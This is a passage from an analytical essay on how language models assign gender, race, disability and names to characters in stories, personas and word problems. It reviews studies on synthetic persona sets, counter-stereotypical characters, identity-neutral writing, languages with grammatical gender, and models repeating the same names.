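The likely reason is that, according to the set's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's job independently of the others. So sex still affected the job, but too weakly. On Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly associated), the link between sex and occupation was 0.21 in the set and 0.36 in Korea. Some of the gap depends on how Bae sorted the personas' job titles into official categories. With a hand-checked sorting, the set preserved over 70% of the real link instead of 58%, but women were still overrepresented among managers and machine operators.

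The personas were further off on military service. Korean men have to serve, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are in active service at any time. In the persona set, about 1% of men aged 19 to 25 were serving, a smaller share than among men in their early thirties. But first names matched each generation well, with old-fashioned names common among people born before 1950 and rare among the young. The software can evidently get a combination right when its designers include it.

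Bae found the largest single error in a briefer check of the American set, where about half of the construction labourers are women, compared with roughly 4% in reality. A woman on a building site might be a welcome change from the stereotype in a story, but a sample with far too many of them would mislead a safety-equipment company deciding which sizes of boots to stock. Bae notes that the statistics can't show whether the set's makers chose to counter the stereotype or failed to reproduce the real pattern, so the makers have to explain in the documentation which they were trying to do.

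According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for the Korean set names the national statistics service as a source but doesn't identify the tables, their dates or how they define the population. An outsider therefore can't tell exactly which population the set is supposed to match, or at what date.

No set of personas can match every combination of attributes. Ten attributes with five categories each produce almost ten million combinations, so a million personas couldn't include them all. Researchers building a set have to decide which links between attributes matter for the task. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, look for those links in a database of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects, then draw the personas' attributes according to what the relevant studies reported. That seems more sensible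 than aiming for general realism, since a study of voting needs accurate links between age, education and politics but can tolerate errors about who works on building sites.

Sometimes, though, a set of personas should overrepresent a small group. A designer who wants to know whether blind customers can use a website needs several blind personas, even if few customers are blind. The standard method in survey research is to include extra members of a small group and then give each of them less weight in overall estimates. If a group is 2% of customers but 20% of the personas, each of its members gets a weight of 0.1. This lets the designer study the group closely without overestimating its share of customers.

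These persona sets also influence later models. Greco and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI used the American personas to generate about 220,000 training examples for each instruction-tuning mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. An error in the personas about who does which job can therefore spread beyond the original research project.

### Names on a worksheet

Classroom exercises are closer to stories in one respect. A word problem in which Maria buys shoes at 20% off doesn't teach pupils who buys shoes, so its characters don't need to match census figures. But a child who works through a worksheet of twenty problems sees twenty names together, along with any pattern in which the boys build rockets and the girls bake cakes.

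Nobody seems to have published a count of the names that models put in word problems, so we don't know how skewed they are. Any skew is easy to control, though, because a model that writes all twenty problems in one reply can refer to its earlier choices and balance them. Docking and colleagues suggest a similar approach for clinical cases, showing a model the patients it has already generated so that the next one differs, but they haven't tested it.

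A more dependable method is to choose the names first, as NVIDIA does with its personas, and have the model write a problem around each one. The names should come from a balanced list rather than being drawn at random each time. If software flipped a coin for the gender of each of the twenty children in a worksheet, about one worksheet in nine would have at least fourteen children of the same gender. A list of ten girls' names and ten boys' names avoids that.

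Joint matching matters here too, because a worksheet with ten girls and ten boys has the right totals even if every girl is shopping and every boy is measuring something. The list should pair names with activities so that both girls and boys appear in each kind of problem. Names that suggest a family origin should also be spread across roles, particularly where one character helps another, because models have often cast Maria as the struggling student. Twenty problems are too few to mirror a country's population, but over a school year a teacher could easily include names from every community in the class.

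Some exercises include claims about a population. A statistics problem might begin "In a hospital with 200 nurses, 100 are men" and ask for a percentage. The arithmetic works with any number, but a pupil could reasonably conclude that half of nurses are men. The clinical standard suits such exercises better than the storyteller's, so the model should either use a realistic figure or make the example obviously invented, for instance by replacing the nurses with dragons.

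## Should a model choose against the stereotype?

An ordinary story doesn't have to match any statistic, so a model could instead make a *counter-stereotypical choice*. This means picking an identity that goes against the common expectation for a role, such as making an engineer a woman or a nurse a man.

Fiction can show what could be as well as what is, and a reader who has never met a woman engineer can meet one in a story. If people judge what is open to them partly by the examples they can recall, an unfamiliar example may help them more than another familiar one. According to In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?*, the companies behind most popular models seem to want them to portray society differently from how it is.

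### Two short stories about maths

In the most relevant experiment, *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes*, Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) tested 336 children aged six to eleven at a North American science centre. A researcher read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl who follow a childhood interest into adult life. In the stereotypical version, the boys loved maths and the girls loved reading, and they grew up to be, for example, a maths professor and a writer. The counter-stereotypical version was the same text with the genders swapped. A third group heard neutral stories about swimming and tennis.

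The children then sorted pictures and spoken words as fast as they could, using two buttons. In one round, maths words shared a button with boys, and in another, with girls. A child who was faster when maths went with boys got a positive score. The average score was 0.20 after stereotypical stories, 0.10 after neutral ones and 0.02 after counter-stereotypical ones.

The gap between the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical groups was 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect for two short stories. Compared with neutral stories, counter-stereotypical stories lowered the score by 0.21 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.126), while stereotypical stories raised it by 0.30 (p = 0.036). The neutral group took part a few months later, so the children weren't randomly assigned to it. With that caveat, the experiment is better evidence for avoiding stereotypical stories than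 for telling counter-stereotypical ones.

It also found no significant change in how strongly the children themselves identified with maths, which is what many parents would care about. The children took the test straight after the stories, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Block and colleagues cite research on adults' racial bias in which the effects of several similar interventions had vanished after 24 hours.

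In an earlier experiment by Galdi and colleagues, six-year-olds coloured in a picture of a girl succeeding at maths. This weakened the girls' association of maths with boys, but not the boys' association, and a stereotypical picture didn't strengthen the association. In Block and colleagues' study, the stories affected boys and girls similarly, and the stereotypical ones did have an effect. The methods differ too much for this to count as a failed replication, but the details aren't settled.

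### When the example backfires

Some counter-stereotypical examples have backfired. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* describes an experiment by Rudman and Phelan in which women read biographies of people in non-traditional roles, such as a female surgeon and a male nurse. Afterwards, the women saw themselves less as leaders and were less interested in traditionally masculine jobs. This may be because a reader compares herself with an exceptional woman and feels she falls short.

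The same review covers a study by Palffy and colleagues that measured a more practical outcome, job applications. Counter-stereotypical framing and role models led more young women to apply for technical jobs, but didn't have the same effect on young men and healthcare jobs. So a policy of countering stereotypes may work for women in engineering but do little for men in nursing.

In the paper's own experiment, more than 1,200 US participants read ten social media exchanges. For two of the four groups, five of the exchanges paired a stereotype about women with a rebuttal written by ChatGPT. One kind of rebuttal gave contrary facts, and the other pointed out that anyone can have the trait. Participants then took a sorting test like the children's, with careers and family in place of maths and reading.

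Overall, the rebuttals did little to reduce bias. Some groups, such as older men, became less biased after certain rebuttals, but younger participants, especially young women, became more biased. Such patterns are more likely to appear by chance when a sample is divided by age and gender, so the subgroup results need repeating. Participants were also poor judges of which rebuttals worked, so a developer can't test this policy by asking users whether they find it effective.

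The findings on role models and stories are more relevant to fiction than those on rebuttals. They suggest that counter-stereotypical examples sometimes help a little, though how long the effect lasts is unknown.

### More women in the same order

Many models already write a higher share of women than the workforce contains, so we can see what happens when a model leans this way. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 to write the opening of a story about someone in a given job, including the character's full name. They covered 106 jobs, with 75 separate conversations per job for each model, and inferred gender from the names. The inferred gender was correct in 98.8% of a hand-checked sample of 3,000 stories.

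Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the jobs, and men did in only five. Averaged over the jobs, the share of men in every model's writing was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the jobs from most male to most female in each model's stories. They compared this ranking with two others, one based on labour statistics and one based on a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of jobs:

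tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for two opposite ones. Averaged over the ten models, it was 0.65 with the human ratings and 0.56 with the labour statistics. Ignoring ties, about 82% of pairs were in the same order in a model's stories as in the human ratings, and about 78% were in the same order as in the labour statistics. All ten models matched the human ratings more closely.

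The four-point gap is small, and part of it may come from the data. The official statistics have one figure for "writers and authors", while the raters scored the two titles separately. The labour ranking can't separate job titles that share a figure, which could lower its agreement with the stories. But Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they asked four models whom an ambiguous pronoun referred to. The models were three to six times as likely to choose the job that fitted the stereotype, and their choices matched people's perceptions better than they matched the job statistics.

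The more important result is that tau is strongly positive. If a model chose against the stereotype for every job, the jobs people think of as male would have the most women in its stories, and tau would be negative. These models instead added women to most jobs and mostly kept the order of the jobs by share of women.

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training. As evidence, they report that men made up 82.0% of protagonists in the same test on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that predates today's post-training methods. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, training text and nearly everything else. In the OLMo 3 study, which compared stages of a single model, the base model already leaned towards women. Post-training probably contributes to the surplus, but comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-4o isn't enough to determine how much.

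### Which jobs change, and which words don't

The reversals also stop at certain kinds of work. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had GPT-3.5 write about 2,100 stories about "a day in the life" of people in 66 jobs, half of which people associate with men and half with women. Women were 66% of the main characters. The jobs that people associate with men split into three groups:

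| What happened in the stories | Examples |
|---|---|
| At least 80% of characters were women | doctor, lawyer, dentist, astronaut, research scientist |
| Roughly even | pilot, chef, professor, banker, executive |
| Male stereotype kept or strengthened | carpenter, butcher, bartender, computer programmer |

Among doctors, the figure was 97%. In jobs that people associate with women, the stereotype got stronger, and all but five of these jobs had no male characters. So GPT-3.5 went against the stereotype mainly for prestigious jobs, and only by putting women in jobs associated with men.

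Spillner suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during post-training may have corrected the best-known examples, such as the doctor who is always a man, but overlooked less familiar ones, such as carpenters. Spillner also acknowledges that the stories may just reflect fiction published online. Spillner can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data.

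A model can also reverse a stereotype about a profession but keep it for senior roles. *Gender representation of health care professionals in large language model-generated stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) varied the rank and personality of the doctors, surgeons and nurses in its prompts. *AI models like ChatGPT think all nurses are women* (Galvin, 2024) reports that the stories overrepresented women among doctors, but women were less likely to be the chief physician, and nearly all the nurses were women.

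A model may change which characters it writes without changing how it describes them. For *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and personas for 63 occupations. All three wrote more women than men, even in most male-dominated jobs, although the gender balance hardly changed for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters.

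The researchers then picked out the words that distinguished women from men within each job when the prompt left gender open. They did the same for prompts that asked for a woman or a man, and compared the two sets of words by meaning:

score = distance from the "asked for a woman" words − distance from the "asked for a man" words

A negative score means that a set of words is closer to the language a model uses when explicitly asked for a woman. The women the models introduced unprompted scored lower than the men, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models. On average, the match with the gendered language was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

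In many occupations, words about care, empathy, appearance, resilience, inspiration and advocacy were typical of the women. Family words were an exception and were more typical of the men. Mickel and colleagues consider the language of resilience harmful because it presents success as a matter of individual effort and excuses unfair institutions. Not everyone will agree with that political interpretation, but the difference in wording doesn't depend on it. If a model makes its engineers women but keeps calling them compassionate and inspiring, it has replaced one stereotype with another.

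Newer evidence points the same way, though it concerns the gender of the child a story is for, not the character's. Among the 62,873 bedtime stories in *Once Upon a Bias*, those for sons used 18.9% more words for high assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for high sociability than matched stories for daughters. These are differences of degree, since nearly every story contained both assertive and caring language.

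### A reversed default is still a default

If a model makes every engineer a woman, its engineers are as uniform as if they were all men. Several models already come close to this with chief executives and in some of the occupations where the occupational audit found a reversed majority. A regular user would soon expect every engineer to be a woman and stop being surprised by it.

Defenders of choosing against the stereotype can point to the many male engineers in films and books. These offset a model's female engineers only while generated text is a small part of what people read, and they don't help a child who hears mostly generated stories.

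A better answer is to go against the stereotype only some of the time. That removes the uniformity, but the instruction to "choose against the stereotype" must then also specify how often.

### Tokenism and preaching

A counter-stereotypical character can feel like a token, especially when the story keeps pointing to the identity. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, women criticised ChatGPT's non-binary characters because the stories dwelt on the characters' gender. One participant summed up the pattern: "For women, it's independence; for non-binary people, it's their identity."

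The fault here is more in the writing than in the choice of character. In a story about a bridge that starts to crack, a model can make the engineer a woman without commenting on it. She can be impatient, wrong about the cause and bad at delegating, like any other fictional engineer. If the plot is about her overcoming people's doubts, the reader gets a lesson that the user didn't ask for.

This answer has a drawback, though. In the stories that Block and colleagues used, the whole plot was about the characters' love of maths. Nobody has shown that a character whose gender isn't mentioned as unusual has the same effect on readers, and she plausibly has less. A developer may have to choose between a version that annoys readers and one that barely influences them. For ordinary fiction the second seems clearly better, since the user wanted a story.

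### Whose story is it?

The most serious objection is that a developer who uses characters to change people's views puts its own values into somebody else's story. A user who asks for a story about a plumber hasn't agreed to have their assumptions about plumbers corrected.

No default is neutral, since a model that always writes male plumbers also influences its readers. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it doesn't fully answer it, because a side effect differs from an attempt to persuade. Most people would accept a developer varying its characters to avoid repetition, but they could reasonably object if it chose characters to improve its readers, particularly without telling them.

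Users can partly resist a model's suggestions. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories, some of them with a tool that suggested the next word, as a phone keyboard does. For each story, the suggestions either all followed gender stereotypes or all opposed them. In some scenarios, the opposing suggestions significantly increased the share of counter-stereotypical stories. But the writers overrode these suggestions much more often than the stereotypical ones, and counter-stereotypical stories did not become the majority in any scenario.

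That is reassuring about users' control, at least when they do the writing. Someone who receives a finished story doesn't make the same series of small decisions. To change the woman plumber, they have to notice her, decide that they mind and ask for a rewrite. The policy's effect is also limited, because people with a firm picture of a character will restore it. Baumler and Daumé regard their result as an upper bound on what changing the suggestions alone could do, since a real product is unlikely to make every suggestion counter-stereotypical.

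The objection is strongest when users are drafting their own fiction and weakest when they have left the whole cast to the model. It doesn't justify keeping a stereotypical default in either case, but it is a reason for a model not to systematically counter stereotypes without telling users.

### What a corrective rule must specify

Nobody could check whether a model had followed the rule "Show more women in technical jobs." A corrective rule like this needs the four decisions that Zheng and colleagues require for any target. It also needs a starting point, because it describes a change from one mix of characters to another.

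A rule for choosing against stereotypes must first specify which groups and jobs it covers. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a rule about women engineers also applies to carpenters, or whether a rule about gender means non-binary characters should become more common. Mickel and colleagues found no non-binary characters in the output of two of the three models they tested.

The direction is easy to get wrong. "More women" and "less stereotyped" are the same instruction for engineers but opposite ones for nurses. Suppose a model's characters are women in 3% of its stories about carpenters, 15% about engineers and 90% about nurses. Three rules that might all be described as correcting for gender bias would have these effects:

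| Job | Starting share of women | Odds of a woman multiplied by 4 in every job | Halfway to an even split | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 3% | 11% | 27% | 97% |
| Engineer | 15% | 41% | 33% | 85% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% | 70% | 10% |

Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman raises the share of women in every job, including nursing, but leaves the jobs ranked in the same order by that share, much as in the stories Chen and colleagues collected. Moving halfway to an even split also keeps the order, but it narrows the gap between carpenters and nurses from 87 points to 43. Only full reversal consistently goes against the stereotype, and it produces casts as lopsided as the ones it replaces. The halfway rule seems the most defensible of the three, though the evidence doesn't show that halfway is the right distance to move.

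The table also shows why a rule has to state an amount. If the only instruction is "more women engineers", a rise from 15% to 16% would comply, and so would a rise to 100%. A checker needs a target and a tolerance, such as 33% plus or minus five percentage points, over a stated number of stories.

Finally, shares add up to 100%, so raising one group's share lowers at least one other's. With two genders it is obvious which share falls, but with race it isn't. Suppose the engineers a model writes about are 60% White, 20% Asian, 10% Hispanic and 10% Black, and a developer wants to double the Black share to 20%. If every other group shrinks in proportion, the result is about 53% White, 18% Asian and 9% Hispanic, so Hispanic engineers become rarer even if they were already too rare. The developer could avoid this by taking all ten points from White characters, but would then have to defend that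 choice openly.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* describes an image tool that requires someone to set in advance what share of images should depict each combination of six races and two genders. The tool has 12 versions of an image generator, one trained for each combination, and picks among them at random according to those shares. Because the shares cover every combination and add up to 100%, anyone can see who gains and who loses, and can count the images to check the result.

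A model could meet its quota of women surgeons in its stories while still making every chief surgeon a man and describing every woman as "compassionate". Checking stories for stereotypes therefore requires comparing the characters' seniority and the words used to describe them, as well as counting the women.

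## Can a model leave the character's identity undescribed?

Mirroring a population and choosing against the stereotype both require a developer to pick a mix of identities and defend it. *Identity-neutral writing*, which leaves an attribute out of the text, seems to avoid this. If a model's stories never give an engineer's gender, nobody can complain that it writes too many male engineers.

### Where it works

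Leaving a character's identity undescribed works best in text so short that readers hardly picture the person. "A shopper buys shoes at 20% off" teaches percentages just as well as a version about Maria. In a longer story, a bus driver who opens the doors and isn't mentioned again doesn't need a name or a pronoun.

Second-person narration also suits an undescribed character. In "You reach the bridge just as the first crack appears", the engineer is "you", which has no gender in English, and readers can put themselves in the role. The writer only has to avoid details that imply a gender, such as a beard.

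Leaving identity out also makes sense when it doesn't affect the plot and the user will probably adapt the text. A novelist who wants help with a scene may find it easier to add a character's identity than to change one the model chose.

A third-person main character is harder to leave undescribed. Repeating "the engineer" soon sounds stilted, and singular "they" is ambiguous. Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison (2024) point out in *What do they mean?* that "they" can refer to a person whose gender is unknown or to a particular non-binary person. A reader of "Sam picked up their hard hat" can't tell whether the story leaves Sam's gender open or presents Sam as non-binary.

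Models rarely try to leave a human character's identity undescribed. The models Zheng and colleagues tested nearly always stated a gender, so the best evidence on neutral stories comes from stories about animals.

### Bears, birds and 23,800 stories

For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh had six models write up to three sentences continuing a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The researchers used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four settings (farm, kitchen, river and store). They ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperature settings per model, which produced 23,800 stories. They then used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

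The models called the animal "it" in 38.2% of stories and used no pronoun in another 19%. The overall figures hide wide differences between models:

| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
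| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People in a survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The last row comes from an earlier survey in which 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, completed almost the same line. They were volunteers, so they may not be typical of the public, and their stories used only the river setting. The paper's headline comparison, that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, uses the models' stories from all four settings. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were feminine, which is closer to five times less likely.

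In the river stories, the models also wrote a smaller share of male animals than people did, 31.6% compared with 39.8%. That is about one-fifth lower than in the survey, while the share of female animals was about four-fifths lower.

The paper argues that relying on neutrality can make gender bias worse by nearly erasing female characters. The table only partly supports this. OLMo 3 was by far the most neutral model but had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had very few. If the models had given every animal a gender, in the same proportions as the animals they did gender, about 95% would have been male, so avoiding gender also kept many male animals out of the stories.

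The differences between animals support the argument better. The models left the cat's gender open in 82% of stories and made it female in roughly 40% of the rest. They gave bears a gender much more often, and only eight of the 3,400 bears were female. In the river stories, the models left gender open far more often than people did for cats (89% compared with 53%) but less often for dogs (36% compared with 43%). So the models mostly left gender open for the animals that were most likely to be female, and still wrote many male dogs and bears.

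It is uncertain why models leave gender open. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh says the team hypothesizes that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but that outsiders can't inspect most of the models. The hypothesis may be wrong, since people in the survey left gender open nearly half the time without any safeguard. OpenAI's newer model was also much less neutral than its older one, which would be surprising if the company were strengthening such a safeguard. The researchers had chosen animals partly because they expected that developers hadn't built safeguards for them, though a general tendency to avoid gender could still carry over from stories about people.

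The study covers only English and only animals, which are easier than people to leave ungendered.

### What readers fill in

A model can leave a character's gender out of a story, but readers may supply it. In the *Pudding* survey, nobody told the respondents what sex the animal was, and three-quarters of those who gave it a gender made it male.

Lindqvist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén (2018), in *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?*, tested the same tendency with people. Participants read a summary of someone applying for a job as an estate agent, an occupation with about equal numbers of women and men in Sweden. They then picked the applicant from photographs of two women and two men. Only the wording that referred to the applicant varied:

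| Wording | Chose a man, US participants | Chose a man, Swedish participants |
|---|---|---|
| "the applicant" | 62% | 68% |
| singular "they" | 68% | not tested |
| "he/she" | 44% | 50% |
| a newer neutral pronoun ("ze" in English, "hen" in Swedish) | 49% | 56% |

Participants chose a man significantly more than half the time for "the applicant" and "they", but not for "he/she" or the newer pronouns. Each group had only about 100 people, so the smaller differences between wordings could be chance. Participants also had to choose a woman or a man, even if they hadn't pictured either. Still, readers tended to picture a man with the two wordings a model would most naturally use for a neutral character.

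Other research on "they" is mixed. In some of the studies published from 1970 to 2022 that Batista da Costa and colleagues reviewed, children took "they" to include both girls and boys. But when children and students made up a story about a character in a 1984 experiment, 42% of the characters were female if the prompt used "he or she" and only 18% if it used "they". Many of these studies are decades old, and "they" has become more familiar as a singular pronoun since then.

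Readers also infer a character's gender from what they know about a job. According to *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn ‘his’ across stereotype contexts*, earlier research found that people take the electrician in "The electrician examined the light fitting" to be a man. This is a serious problem for using identity-neutral writing to counter stereotypes. Even if a model never used pronouns for electricians, most readers might still picture men, and an audit that counted pronouns would find no skew.

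A physical description can suggest a character's gender even when it contains no gendered words. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected 316 phrases about appearance, such as "short hair" and "a defined jawline", from language models, people and six novels. They asked 304 US participants to rate how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each attribute. For 53% of the phrases, participants associated the attribute significantly more with one gender than with the others. Participants rated the phrases in isolation, so the effect within a story could be weaker or stronger. A careful writer could use the remaining phrases, but deleting "she" and keeping the description often won't make a character gender-neutral.

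There is less direct evidence about race. In *I am a scientist*, students gave their first impressions of the author of an invented biology reference, "Lee, M. (2019)". Students assumed the author was a man in 59% of the 136 usable answers and from a Western country in 54%. They explicitly said the author was white in 26%. The last figure may be too low, since some students could have pictured a white author without saying so. The surname also matters, because "Lee" is common in both English-speaking and East Asian countries.

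As with gender, the rest of the description can suggest a race. In the undergraduate thesis *Visualizing Race*, Munday (2023) had participants read a description of a film character and then build an avatar for the character. The description contained racial stereotypes but no physical or cultural cues to race, and the stereotypes still led participants to think of the character in racial terms. This is weak evidence from a small project, but it suggests that leaving out race won't help if the plot relies on a racial stereotype.

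Stating one attribute doesn't stop readers from guessing another. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* cites research in which people asked to think of a Black or White person tended to imagine a man, though the tendency was weaker when they were asked to think of an Asian person. So if a story mentions its characters' race but not their gender, readers may still imagine most of them as men.

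Withholding an identity can be useful if the story reveals it later. Salon's *Can you identify?* (2012) describes an experiment in which some readers learned only late in a story that the main character was gay. These readers reported more favourable attitudes towards gay people than the other readers, and were less likely to see the character as stereotypically gay. White readers of stories about Black characters showed similar results. A story that never reveals the character's identity can't have this effect.

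### Disability outside the plot

Disability is the easiest attribute to leave out, but leaving it out is probably less neutral than leaving out any other. Readers of a story about an undescribed nurse may picture different races or ages, but very few are likely to picture a nurse who uses a wheelchair. Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally, though it is a reasonable guess, because readers expect a story to mention anything that changes how a character gets up the stairs or answers the phone. If the story doesn't, they will probably assume the character isn't disabled.

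A seemingly fair rule, such as mentioning disability only when it matters to the plot, can therefore limit disabled characters to stories about disability. Suppose disability matters to the plot in 10 of 1,000 stories. The disabled characters in those ten might learn to accept their disability or inspire somebody else. Readers will assume the characters in the other 990 are non-disabled, so disabled people will seem to be missing from stories about other things, such as solving a murder or missing a train.

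The alternative is *incidental disability*, where a character is disabled in a story about something else. An engineer investigating a cracked bridge could take out her hearing aids before entering the turbine hall, or sign to a colleague across the river. If the model added details like these to 50 of the other 990 stories, five in six of its disabled characters would be in stories that aren't about disability.

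Stories are full of details that play no role in the plot, such as an engineer's red scarf, though some readers may object that these are a distraction. A better objection is that a model can get the details wrong, for instance by having a deaf character overhear a conversation. The writer has to keep a disability consistent throughout the story, which takes more care than mentioning a scarf.

Many disabilities also wouldn't show in a short story. An undescribed engineer could have epilepsy or chronic pain without contradicting the text. But this does little to make disabled people visible, since readers have no reason to imagine the disability.

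Incidental mention could work for sexual orientation and religion too. In a story about a stolen painting, a detective can phone his husband to say he'll be late. In each case, the model has to state an identity that the plot doesn't require, which is the opposite of identity-neutral writing.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Neutral writing is fairly easy in English because most English nouns, verbs and adjectives have no gender. In Spanish, an engineer is either *ingeniero* or *ingeniera*, and a tired one is *cansado* or *cansada*. But Spanish writers can drop the subject pronoun, so "*llegó al puente*" can mean that he or she arrived at the bridge. Spanish also has nouns such as *persona* that keep one form for everyone. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) reports that such nouns made it harder to classify people in Spanish texts by gender.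 These nouns can therefore help a writer leave a character's gender unstated, though few writers could keep calling a main character "the person" for several pages.

Hiding gender is harder in Czech and Slovenian, because past-tense verbs also show it. A Czech narrator who says "I went" has to choose between *šel jsem* for a man and *šla jsem* for a woman. "You went" requires the same choice, so first- and second-person narration, which can hide gender in English, don't hide it in an ordinary past-tense Czech story. Switching to the present tense removes gender from the verbs but not from the adjectives.

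In *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, Derner and Batistič (2025) wrote 100 prompts for short stories set in places such as a call centre, without specifying anyone's gender, and gave them to six models per language. Another model then listed every word in the stories that referred to a person and marked that person as male or female.

In Czech, the ratio of masculine to feminine words ranged from 1.02 for Gemma 2, a Google model, to 5.11 for the small Mistral 7B. In Slovenian, the same two models had the lowest and highest ratios, 0.88 and 2.22. These figures count words rather than characters, so a woman described with many adjectives counts more than a man described with few. They also include masculine words that refer to mixed groups. Most of the models are small or old, but the spread shows that a language's grammar alone doesn't determine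 the ratio.

Readers of these languages don't understand the masculine form as neutral, though some writers treat it that way. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, cite an experiment with plural job titles. English readers followed the stereotype, picturing beauticians as women and politicians as men. French and German readers, who saw masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for beauticians.

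Doyen and Todirascu then gave six models 10,000 everyday French prompts that contained no masculine generics. Among the answers that mentioned people, roughly 69% to 76% used masculine generics, about the same share as in answers written by humans. When the prompts contained masculine generics, 79% of all answers did too. The models' main neutral alternative was *personne*, and they hardly ever used paired forms such as "he or she". These results show what a French model is likely to produce if its developer only tells it not to specify gender, although the answers were to practical questions and were not stories.

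Even a neutral French noun may not leave a character's gender open. *Neutral is not fair enough* found that French readers tend to take nouns such as *enfant* (child) as masculine. It suggests this is because people usually see these nouns with masculine articles when the person could be of either sex.

A developer therefore can't use the same rule for neutral writing in every language. In a Czech or Slovenian story, the model usually has to give the main character a gender by the first past-tense verb, so the developer again has to decide how often that character should be a woman.

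## Can a model vary its characters at random?

A developer who has decided how often a main character should be a woman still has to make the stories come out that way. One method is *randomized diversity*, which means drawing each character's attributes by chance from a chosen distribution. (Choosing the distribution takes the same four decisions that Zheng and colleagues require for any target.)

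Random choice suits chatbots because it requires no memory of earlier conversations. If a chatbot writes one engineer in each of ten thousand conversations, and chooses each time between a man and a woman with equal odds, about half the engineers will be women.

Telling a model to be diverse can change which character it writes most often without making its characters more varied, because every conversation gets the same instruction. If the model's most likely response to that instruction is an engineer with a Chinese surname, most users will get an engineer with a Chinese surname.

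### A hundred Marcus Chens

In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of several roles. The model named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times.

A reader who reads one story about a character named Marcus Chen may think the model varies its characters' backgrounds. But if the model uses that character in a hundred stories, he is as uniform a default as a character named David would be.

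Other roles had more variety in the names than in the people. The 100 plumbers had 46 different names, but all were conventionally male and most of the surnames were Italian, Irish or Polish. The 100 women living in York had 15 different surnames, but all were called Eleanor. An audit that counted only distinct full names would miss these patterns.

Models also repeat whole casts of characters. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude to invent experts, using 30 prompts each for one, two and three people. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its responses to the single-expert prompts. When asked for two experts, it paired her with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. In 20% of its responses to the three-expert prompts, Claude Opus 4 used both of those names plus Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. The names suggest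 Hispanic, Chinese and Nigerian origins, so any one of these casts looks diverse on its own.

The name Elena Vasquez had fallen to 6% of responses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, about two in 30. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression, though the counts can't show what Anthropic intended. The decline of one name also doesn't prove that the characters became more varied, because another name may replace it, as Elena Vasquez replaced an earlier favourite, Elena Rodriguez.

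These characters have spread well beyond private chats. On Zenodo, an open research repository, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records attributed to two non-existent journals, with Elena Vasquez the most frequently listed author. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026), a company selling AI-generated medical research listed her as its founder, then removed her name after 404 Media reported on it.

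### Elias in the lighthouse

The repetition is just as strong when the prompt doesn't specify a job. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They gave each model five variants of "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven jobs and "lighthouse", which was in 51.2% of the stories.

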